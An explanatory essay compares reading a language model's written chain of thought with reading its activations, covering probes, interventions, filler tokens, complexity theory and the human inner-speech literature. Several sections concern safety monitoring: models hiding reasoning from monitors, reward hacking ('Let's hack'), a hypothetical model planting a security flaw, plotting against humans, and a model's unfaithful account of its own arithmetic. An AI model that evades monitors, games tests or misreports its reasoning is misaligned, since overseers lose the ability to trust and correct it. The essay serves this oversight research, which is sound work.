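# Is a Neural Network Easier to Understand When It Reasons in Words?

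## What would it mean to read a network's thinking?

A language model is a neural network that continues text one word at a time. To produce each word, it does arithmetic on long lists of unlabelled numbers that no programmer wrote. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. To learn why a model gave an answer, or what it is about to do, researchers can study either the numbers, as the field of interpretability does, or the written reasoning. Work on the written reasoning is newer and mostly hopes to catch misbehaviour early.

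### From a question to a token

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin".

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table learned during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers alternate between two kinds. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, so the position of "is" can receive information about "Dallas". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately.

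Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process in terms of a residual stream: the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. No layer replaces the stream. Each computes an update and adds it on, so if x is the stream before a layer, the stream after it is

x + layer(x)

and at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer while it processes one token. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers, so a prompt of ten tokens produces nearly a thousand such vectors.

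After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A high score for "Austin" makes "Austin" the likely output. That completes one forward pass, a single run through all the layers. The model then adds the new token to the end of the text and begins the next forward pass. During this pass, attention can still reach the vectors at earlier positions, but the last layer's output can reach the first layer only as that token.

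Lindsey and colleagues found patterns of activity that stood for Texas, even though the word "Texas" appears nowhere in this exchange. "Dallas" helped to switch on these patterns, which in turn promoted "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time. If someone had asked the model to reason first, it might have written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", and the intermediate step would have been in the text as well as in the vectors.

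So there are two things to read, the activations and the written text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish three versions of the text: the raw reasoning, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation that a user finally sees. A summary can leave out the hedging and backtracking in the raw reasoning, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Some models pass intermediate steps along as vectors and never write them down (latent reasoning), which leaves only the activations to read.

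*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* uses a distinction from philosophy between the content of a representation, which is the thing represented, and its vehicle, which is the part of the system that carries it. In the Dallas example, the content is Texas. In written reasoning, the vehicle is the word "Texas", which any reader of English easily understands. In the activations, somebody has to discover which pattern is the vehicle and what it represents. The patterns also overlap, because a vector stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

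### Legible, faithful, monitorable

People who call a model's reasoning "readable" may mean any of three things, and a model can have each without the other two.

Something is legible if a human reader can understand it, even if it doesn't describe the computation accurately. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when the researchers traced the computation, they found a different method. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another looked up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two combined to give 95. The model's explanation was legible but false, so an observer could not have told from it which method the model had used.

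A text is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A text can be faithful even if nobody can follow it. If a model used a cipher its readers could not break to write down exactly the steps that led to its answer, the text would be faithful, but those readers could not use it as an explanation or a warning.

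Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score chains of thought on legibility and, separately, on "coverage", which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A text in cipher can earn full marks for coverage if an expert who decoded it would find every step there. But full coverage doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a text might contain a good argument that the network never used. Emmons and colleagues chose to measure coverage partly because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to check faithfulness directly.

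A model is monitorable when an observer can detect a stated property of its behaviour from the available material. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an example that involves no words. They studied a small transformer that counts the objects in an image and holds a vector of 768 numbers for each patch of the image, which nobody can read by eye. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from activations, on these vectors. From the final-layer vector of a single patch containing an object, the probe gave the correct total count more than 90% of the time. The network made no errors on its test images, so the probe was in effect predicting the network's answer. But when they replaced those vectors with vectors from a different image, the network's answer stayed the same, which showed that the vectors revealed the answer without helping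 to produce it.

Whether a model is monitorable depends on who is monitoring it and for what purpose. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model in the study, it gave the right grade 42% of the time, while marking every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the jury accepted the model's claim that null characters in a string would cause a buffer overflow. No overflow occurs, because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. The weak point was the jury, since a human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human grades.

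In another test, the same researchers added a false hint, attributed to an expert, to factual questions and asked a monitor to spot the cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. The monitor got all 22 right. A rule that ignored the reasoning and looked only at the final answer would have done the same, so this success is no evidence that the reasoning was faithful. Both experiments are small (the jury result rests on 59 cases), but they are enough to show that a monitoring score cannot substitute for a faithfulness score.

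### Present in the vector, or used by the network?

A researcher could try to read activations with a probe. To look for "Texas", they could run the model on many prompts about American cities, save the vector at the last position each time, and label it with the right state. Training the simplest kind of probe then means finding a direction w and an offset b such that the score w·h + b is high for vectors h from prompts about Texan cities and low for the rest. The model's weights don't change. If the probe also works on cities that weren't in its training data, the vectors contain enough information to recover the state.

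Decoding "Texas" from the network's activations on the Dallas prompt does not show that the network worked out the state and used it. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains the activations, so hidden states hold no information that the input lacks. The prompt contains the word "Dallas", and a sufficiently powerful probe could learn for itself which cities are in Texas, then output "Texas" for a vector that carried only the city's name.

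*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a check for this that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, which is to train the same kind of probe on a control task where each word has a random label. A probe that does well on random labels must be memorising, so the gap between its real score and its control score is a better guide than the real score alone. But the check cannot rule out that the probe has picked up something merely correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech, or that later layers ignore the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists both possibilities.

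To show use, one has to change something. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation or a text, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. One version removes information. The researcher finds the probe's direction w, subtracts from each vector h its component along w,

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

and repeats with fresh probes until none of them can recover the property. If the network's behaviour stays the same, it did not depend on the information that these probes could find. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 under the name "amnesic probing". Their result, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises it, was that how well a probe performs need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task.

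In a more telling test on the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the patterns for Texas and activated patterns for California taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Damage to a network can change its answer for many reasons, but random damage would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had put in. If a prediction is less specific, researchers need to compare the result with the effect of a random change. When Li and colleagues removed a probe's direction from the model that analysed code, 15 of 59 verdicts changed. Removing a random direction changed between 5 and 11, so the probe's direction mattered less than the 15 alone would suggest.

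The counting network shows that a probe can also miss information the network uses. In the middle layers, probes poorly recovered the count from the vectors of patches containing objects. Yet when Huang and Chang moved one of these vectors from an image with two objects into an image with one, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. A researcher who relied only on the probes would have looked for the mechanism in the wrong layers.

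Interventions also have limits. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If altering a component changes the answer, the component matters, but several accounts of what it does may fit. They also note that when researchers disable part of a model, later parts can partly compensate, so a weak effect does not prove that the disabled part was unused. And the patterns that Lindsey and colleagues manipulate come from a more interpretable but imperfect copy of the original network, and this copy gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Sacramento result is therefore good evidence about one prompt, but it does not mean that anyone can do the same for an arbitrary question.

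### What counts as a plan

People often want to read a network's thinking to learn what it will do next. Here, a plan means a future step or goal that the network represents and that shapes the outputs before it. This definition is stricter than it may look, but it doesn't require awareness or intention.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to produce a context into which the word fits. Being able to predict future tokens from the activations is not enough. Their example is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may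 stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" in any case, so the representation of Austin did not shape the words before it. By the same reasoning, the hidden "Texas" in the Dallas prompt is an intermediate step and not a plan.

To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an", a choice that depends on a word it has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen found that patterns for "accountant" were already active before the article in Qwen-3 models. When they set such patterns to zero, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct. When they amplified the patterns in cases where a model had got the article wrong, "an" became more likely. These changes had almost no effect on "a", which the models tend to write by default.

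*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition of planning. It requires that suppressing the representation of a future word change the next token and also at least one token between that and the future word. Taken literally, this excludes "an accountant", because there is no token between "an" and "accountant". The looser definition seems better for a comparison with written reasoning, because it covers a plan for one word as well as a plan for a whole project, and because it applies to text. Suppose a model writes "first find the state, then its capital". Whether that sentence is a plan depends on whether it shapes what the model writes next. Researchers can test this too by intervening, in this case by editing the sentence and letting the model continue from there.

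The question is whether a person can learn what a network is going to do, and why, more easily from the words it writes than from its activations, the vectors it computes with. People can usually read written reasoning without special tools, but it may not faithfully reflect how the network reached its answer. Activations are part of the computation, but a person needs a probe or some other tool to interpret them, and the tool's output also needs checking. The comparison changes with the task, the reader, and how developers train the model. The appeal of reasoning in words also rests partly on the idea that people think in words and can report what they think, so that idea needs examining too.

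## Why might reasoning in words be easier to read?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. If a problem needs a longer chain of dependent steps, the model has to output some intermediate result as a token and take it as input in a later pass. The model learned to use those tokens from text that people wrote, so a person should be able to read them and follow at least the part of the reasoning that went through the text.

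Theorists have proved versions of the mathematical claims about layers and tokens. Whether people can read the resulting reasoning depends on how developers train the model, and has to be tested empirically.

### Five cups and a list of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and someone swaps them two at a time, by position. Writing down the order after each swap gives:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
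|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 and 5 | C E B A D |

A model that has to answer at once receives the whole list of swaps but writes nothing before its answer. It could use one layer for each swap, so that a vector after the first layer holds the order after the first swap, and so on. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it would then run out after 96 swaps. A longer prompt would not help, because within a pass information only moves from lower layers to higher ones, even when attention carries it to another position.

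If the model writes out the order after every swap, it does the same small job for each row. It looks up the last order, finds the next swap and exchanges two letters. For a thousand swaps the model must write a thousand rows, but the network can stay shallow. In general, a network with L layers that writes T tokens can perform up to about L × T operations in sequence instead of L. For GPT-3 and a text of 1,000 tokens, the limit rises from 96 operations to about 96,000.

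The network could track the cups more quickly in one pass, though, by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, turning each pair into a single rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Each round's combinations can happen in parallel, so a thousand swaps take only ten rounds. The number of layers must still grow with the list, but so slowly that a deep network that had learned this method could handle any list a person is likely to write. The number of layers is therefore a poor guide to how many reasoning steps fit into a pass, because that also depends on whether the steps can be rearranged to run in parallel and whether the network has learned to do so.

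### What written steps add, in theory

Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates, where a circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. The theory holds the number of layers constant and lets the input be arbitrarily long. Saying that transformers "cannot" solve a problem therefore means that no single network solves it at every input length, even with ideal weights. Real models only take inputs up to some maximum length.

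A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, provided the number of digits it keeps in its arithmetic grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

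Tracking five cups is probably outside TC⁰. Barrington proved in 1986 that it is as hard as any problem in the class NC¹, where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does in the pairing method. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through lists of every length without writing anything down.

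In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit if it writes one token per gate. For each gate, attention retrieves the input values from the text so far, an MLP layer computes the result, and the model writes it as a 0 or a 1. Because that token is fed back into the first layer, the model can use all its layers again for the next gate. The proof allows a different network for each input length, whereas in practice the same network handles inputs of different lengths.

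How much the writing helps depends on how much of it there is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work this out for an input of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory, which probably excludes finding out whether a route exists through a map of one-way streets |
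| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time |

The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly generalised version of the step that rescales vectors between layers. The limits hold without those assumptions, but the claim that particular problems exceed them depends on unproved conjectures, such as the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

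Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem, in a version where each step may rearrange all five cups. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five. With the intermediate orders written out, even shallow networks solved it. The benefit came from writing a result and reading it again, not just from seeing the intermediate orders in training. When the researchers trained other networks to predict the same orders but gave them no chance to read their own predictions back, those networks still could not solve the problem well.

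The theorems show that on some problems information has to pass through the text, but they don't establish what that text will look like. In the proof, it is a string of 0s and 1s rather than English, and nobody could follow it without a diagram of the circuit.

### How the idea arose

The hope that models would reason in text people can follow predates the models that routinely do so. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, announced its Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI hypothesized that training a language model to produce visible thoughts would make it easier to understand. It wanted to test this on text adventures, in which a player types actions and a narrator describes what happens next. Human authors would write the stories and also record what the narrator was thinking. In MIRI's sample, someone shouts in a school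 of magic. In the recorded thoughts, the narrator notes that a character, Lior, knows the voice belongs to Morven, a fire mage, and will worry about a fire. Lior voices that worry in the next passage.

MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories, at about 1,000 steps each, and a further $1 million for anyone who could produce a hundred more. It estimated that one story would take a skilled author two months. If the project worked, an untrained observer could predict the story from the thoughts, and changing the thoughts would change the story in a controllable way. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that relied on human-like thoughts in AI, but he wanted evidence on whether such thoughts were possible. MIRI closed the project in May 2024. By then, researchers could get a model to write out its reasoning without paid authors, having found in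 2021 and 2022 that a suitable prompt was enough.

In 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed an oversight method based on this idea, called "externalized reasoning oversight". Developers would have a model write out its reasoning, check that this reasoning really led to the answer, and screen it for anything they disapproved of, such as a plan to deceive.

In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023), Fabien Roger used rough numbers to argue that a language model would have to do most of its plotting in writing, because one forward pass has too few sequential steps to find a workable plan to defeat humanity. A person takes minutes to come up with a complex deceptive plan, and a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so the human version involves more than 100,000 steps in sequence. Roger expected models to have fewer than 2,000 layers before 2030, since deeper ones would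 cost too much to train. His hypotheses also required that the first AI able to automate all cognitive work be built around language models and use English for complex tasks. He gave the whole set about a 20% chance of being true if such an AI arrived before 2030.

The comparison with neurons is loose. A layer does arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, and nobody knows how many neuron firings that equals. Roger acknowledged that a trained network might plan in far fewer steps than a brain does, or that an AI exceptionally good at hacking might do great harm without much planning.

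### Reasoning that must be written, and reasoning that merely tends to be

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) brought the argument to a much wider audience. Its authors, who included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended that developers track how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. They gave two reasons to expect the text to be useful. A model cannot finish a hard enough task without writing out its reasoning, and it may do the same on easier tasks out of habit. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

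The difference matters because habits can change. A developer who penalises long chains of thought might train a model to skip steps it never needed to write, and a model that detects that someone is reading its reasoning might leave things out. In both cases, the model would still have to write on tasks too hard to do within its layers alone. In a talk later that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) argued that critics overstate the unreliability of written reasoning because they mostly test it on questions that models can answer without it. He added that current models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

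If a task requires a model to reason in writing, some of its reasoning must appear in the text, but the part an overseer cares about may not, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model writes a long program and deliberately includes a security flaw. It may need pages of notes to get the program right, but the decision to include the flaw might take only a few of the network's layers, and the notes could contain no sign of it. The argument from necessity is strongest when the harmful part of the task is also the hard part, as with a plan that has to anticipate and evade several security measures.

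Roger expected the text to stay in readable English because a model learns most of what it knows, including how to reason, from human text. To use a private code, the model would have to develop new machinery to write and read it, and he doubted that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, gives precise enough feedback to build that machinery. Korbak and colleagues similarly think that pretraining on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as people do.

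This is the weakest step of the argument. If developers reward a model only for correct answers, nothing in the reward favours text that people can read, and earlier experiments found that language models trained this way can drift from legible English. Roger acknowledged that he might be wrong if reinforcement learning proved stronger than he expected. He also pointed out that a model pressed to be both brief and accurate would benefit from hiding information in ordinary-looking sentences. By November 2025, Korbak had reported that models were already using some words in idiosyncratic ways, though it was unclear how much this hampered monitoring.

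### Dots in place of words

A stronger challenge comes from experiments with filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens such as dots. If a model answers better after a row of dots than it does immediately, it must be doing useful computation as it processes the dots, and a person reading them would learn nothing about that computation.

The first tests on commercial models found no such effect. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots, and the model performed no better than when it answered immediately. Kshitij Sachan's *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) reports the same result for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 with filler such as "a b c d e".

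Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that the design of a transformer allows the effect. They trained a small four-layer transformer on a puzzle called 3SUM. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, ignoring carries. Given 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10, and so do the second digits. The network can use each dot to add one pair of strings and then, in the next layer, to search for a third string that cancels their sum. At the final token, it can check whether any of these searches succeeded. With twelve strings in the list, the network was right 66% of the time without dots, which is close to chance for this puzzle, and 100% of the time with them.

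The dots give the network more positions at which to work in parallel, but no extra depth. They are the same whatever the network has computed, so they cannot carry a result back to the first layer. Formally, a transformer with filler tokens remains within TC⁰ as long as the number of dots is at most some fixed power of the input length. Dots would not let it track five cups through arbitrarily long lists.

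Using the dots was also hard to learn. The small transformer needed training examples that split the puzzle into independent sums, one for each pair. When it was trained only on examples with dots, it did no better than a network that answered immediately. It also failed to learn to use the dots from examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning. Pfau and colleagues concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

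Newer models do benefit, and without any special training. Ryan Greenblatt found this in tests published in 2025 and 2026 on several commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On questions that chain three facts together, counting up to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, describe those results and extend them to models whose internals anyone can inspect. They used four kinds of question:

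| Question | Model | Correct at once | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add another to it | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Recall a name and give its last letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

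Dots worked about as well as numbers or letters of the alphabet in their usual order. Scrambled numbers and letters helped less, and filler placed before the question did not help at all, which makes sense if the network uses the extra positions to work on the question. Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable size, gained only a little on the letter questions and nothing on addition. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in text, also gained from filler when the researchers suppressed its reasoning. When they showed it examples and told it not to reason in words, it usually produced the filler by itself.

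To find out what happened at the dots, Brauer and colleagues took the vectors there and applied the step that normally turns a model's last vector into scores for tokens. For example, when DeepSeek V3 had to add two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. They then gave the highest-scoring tokens to a second language model, without the original question, and asked what the first model had been thinking about. On questions that the first model got right, the second model's top two guesses included the hidden values 82% to 94% of the time.

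The network used these values as well as storing them. The researchers took what attention reads at the dots in one question and copied it into a run on another. In the simplest addition task, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th place to 11th in the second run's ranking of possible answers, and became the output in 13% of runs.

In these experiments, a reader could learn nothing from the text but could read the vectors with fairly simple tools. This is the opposite of what people usually expect, but it was shown only under favourable conditions, because every hidden value was a number or a name that corresponds to a token, and nobody had trained the models to conceal anything. Brauer and colleagues make no claim about goals or intentions, which may not correspond to any single word.

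### How much can a model do without writing?

The argument from depth applies only to tasks that a model cannot complete in its layers, so its value for safety depends on which tasks those are. The "correct at once" figures give some idea. One of the equation problems reduces to finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. The model has to double 51, subtract 21, multiply by 3 and subtract 79 to get 164, and each step needs the result of the previous one. DeepSeek V3, with about 60 layers, solved 31% of such problems in the single pass that produced its answer, and 61% with dots.

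The model's errors are also consistent with depth being the constraint. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer to a two-number addition after filler, its vectors usually contained both numbers but not the sum, so it had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. In 2024, Biran and colleagues found something similar with questions that chain two facts, such as who the mother of a certain singer is. Models tended to identify the singer in early layers and the mother in later ones. When the researchers fed a vector from a late layer back in at an earlier one, giving the network more layers to work with, up to 66% of the wrong answers became right. Writing down the singer's name would have a similar effect, since the name would re-enter the network at the first layer.

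Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written reasoning on the equation problems. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread across more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is what one would expect if dots allow more computation in parallel but no more steps in sequence. The comparison covers only one model and one task, and the researchers treat it as a visual impression.

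As models improve, they can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Without filler or written reasoning, Kimi K2.5 solved 39% of the two-number additions and 31% of the equation problems, compared with 27% and 18% for Kimi K2. These are still very small problems, and a chain of four calculations is much simpler than a plan to break into a computer network. But Korbak and colleagues expect that as models do more in their activations, fewer tasks will require written reasoning. A developer could also reduce the need for it abruptly by adopting a design that passes vectors from one step to the next.

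Test scores reveal such a change only after someone has built the model. Opaque serial depth, a measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2026, depends only on the design. It is the length of the longest chain of operations that does not pass through something a person can interpret. If written tokens count as interpretable, the number of layers in an ordinary transformer limits this length, however much text the model produces. A design that feeds vectors back into the network removes that limit. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, develops the measure in *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* and wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. But the measure treats written tokens as legible, so a model that reasoned in a private code would score as well as one that reasoned in plain English.

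## How much human thought is in words, and how accurate are people's reports of it?

People tend to read a model's written reasoning as they would a colleague's explanation of a decision. They assume that words can express the colleague's thinking and that the colleague can report it correctly. Philosophers and psychologists debated both assumptions long before language models existed.

### Three views of thought and language

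The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in *Thought and Language* (1934) that verbal thought is speech turned inward. Young children often talk to themselves aloud as they play. Vygotsky believed they do this to direct their own actions, as adults had earlier done by speaking to them. When his team made a task harder, for example by leaving a child who wanted to draw without the right pencil, this talk nearly doubled. He thought older children still talk to themselves, but silently.

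Vygotsky thought that some thinking happens without inner speech, and that inner speech itself is heavily abbreviated because people already know what they are thinking about and can leave out everything except what is new. If he was right, a transcript of someone's inner speech could be in plain English and still make little sense to anyone else.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner language, now often called Mentalese, that is distinct from any spoken language. To learn what "dog" means, a child has to guess which things the word applies to and test that guess. The child must be able to represent the guess before knowing the word, so Fodor concluded that people must have a medium of thought before they learn any spoken language. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn added that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think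 that Mary loves John, as one would expect if people build both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules.

The argument about learning has the awkward consequence that Mentalese must be innate, since nobody could have learned it if learning a language always requires an earlier one. Fodor accepted this and held that most of the concepts expressed by single words are innate too, but few philosophers accepted that further claim. The argument from structure is also open to doubt, since a neural network might handle the two thoughts about John and Mary equally well without containing anything like a sentence. Even if Fodor was right and human thought is made of sentences, nobody could read them without a translation.

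On a third view, adults think without language and use it mainly to communicate their thoughts. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, defend this view with evidence from brain damage and brain imaging. They leave open whether thought uses symbols, as Fodor believed, or something closer to the activity of an artificial neural network.

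### Thinking without language

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, often from a stroke. In severe cases, people lose both vocabulary and grammar, so they can't put a thought into a sentence or understand a sentence they hear. Fedorenko and colleagues cite many such people who can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believes. If those abilities depended on English words or syntax, they should have disappeared too.

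The imaging studies use healthy volunteers. Researchers first locate each person's language areas by comparing brain activity while the person reads or hears sentences with activity during a similar task without meaningful language, such as reading made-up words. They then scan the same person during other kinds of thinking. The language areas respond whether someone is listening, reading, speaking or writing, but they show little activity while the person does arithmetic, follows a logical argument, reads computer code or thinks about another person's beliefs. Other brain networks are active during those tasks.

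People can also have fluent language when their reasoning is impaired. Those with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, often have an intellectual disability but close to typical language. So even in humans, fluent sentences are weak evidence of good reasoning.

Fedorenko and colleagues also argue from the design of language. Most words have several meanings. The linguist Noam Chomsky has taken this as a sign that language did not develop for communication, since ambiguity makes speech harder to understand. They reply that ambiguity lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener can work out from context. Thoughts do not seem ambiguous to the person who has them, so an ambiguous language would be an odd medium for thinking.

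In a reply published the same year, *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. If he is right, tests on tasks that people can do without words miss the thoughts that only language makes possible. But he argues from aesthetics and linguistic theory. To support this claim, he would need to name a kind of thinking that people with severe aphasia cannot do. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that someone may yet find one.

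A follower of Chomsky could also say that thought depends on an abstract grammatical system, that spoken sentences are only its output, and that aphasia leaves it intact. The imaging results make this harder to believe, because the areas that showed little activity are the language areas. These are the obvious place for such a system, since they process meaning and grammar in the same way for speech, writing and signing. Placing the system elsewhere in the brain more or less means adopting Fodor's view that the inner language is not the one people speak.

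The weaker claim that people use words for some kinds of thinking is harder to dismiss. In 1999 Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, disorientated adult volunteers by turning them around, and asked them to find it. People normally used both the shape of the room and the colour of the wall. While repeating a recorded passage aloud, they used only the shape, which suggests they needed words to combine the two. Fedorenko and colleagues think the evidence from aphasia contradicts this idea, because people without language can still combine different kinds of information. Healthy adults might still use words to do so when words are available.

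Most people with aphasia had decades of language before they lost it, so the abilities they still have cannot show whether people need language to develop those abilities. Some deaf children of hearing parents spend years with almost no language, spoken or signed. They can still learn mathematics and reason about chains of causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. The delay may mean that language builds the ability to reason, or only that these children missed much of what other children learn by being told.

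There is strong evidence that adults can do many kinds of reasoning without language. The evidence on how often they do is much weaker, because someone who could plan a journey without words may still talk it through in their head.

### Sampling inner speech

Since the 1970s the psychologist Russell Hurlburt has studied what people experience from moment to moment. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, participants carry a beeper that goes off at random and note what they were experiencing in the instant before each beep. Interviewers go through the notes with them, usually within a day. The interviewers avoid leading questions such as "Were you talking to yourself?" They then write a description of each moment, which other members of the team check and revise.

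Heavey and Hurlburt (2008), in *The phenomena of inner experience*, collected ten moments of inner experience from each of 30 people. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 28% of these moments included inner speech. The share for each person ranged from zero to about three quarters. Mental images, feelings, attention to sensations such as a colour or an itch, and unsymbolized thinking were also common, and a moment could include several of these at once. Unsymbolized thinking is Hurlburt's term for a definite thought with no words or images in it. For example, someone might wonder whether a friend will come by car without saying anything inwardly or picturing a car.

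Questionnaires give much higher figures for inner speech than sampling does. When Heavey and colleagues asked 260 psychology students how often they talked to themselves in their inner voice, and how much of their inner experience was in words, the average answer was 68%. Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics*, found that the frequencies from questionnaires were two to four times as high as those from sampling.

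Studies that use beepers still disagree about how common inner speech is. *Inner Speech*, a 2015 review, describes an early study in which college students filled in a short form after each beep and reported an interior monologue about three quarters of the time. The review gives a figure of 20% to 25% for Hurlburt's method. Hurlburt (2018) discusses two beeper studies of people reading, in which the estimates of inner speech differed by a factor of about 20.

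Hurlburt thinks the higher figures reflect what people believe about themselves. In *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand*, he and his colleagues found that many people expect to be talking to themselves and so report inner speech when the beeper goes off. When these people examine particular moments more carefully, they find that it is rare or absent.

Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl (2024), in *Comparing incomparables*, think the sampling may be at fault. A participant may have to remember a brief experience for up to 24 hours, and the final record is an interviewer's interpretation of that memory. People also leave out things that nobody asks about. In an earlier experiment by Uttl and a colleague, people who had just watched videos of car accidents seldom mentioned that the road was dry, but almost all answered correctly when asked. If people find inner speech just as unremarkable,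 open questions will miss some of it.

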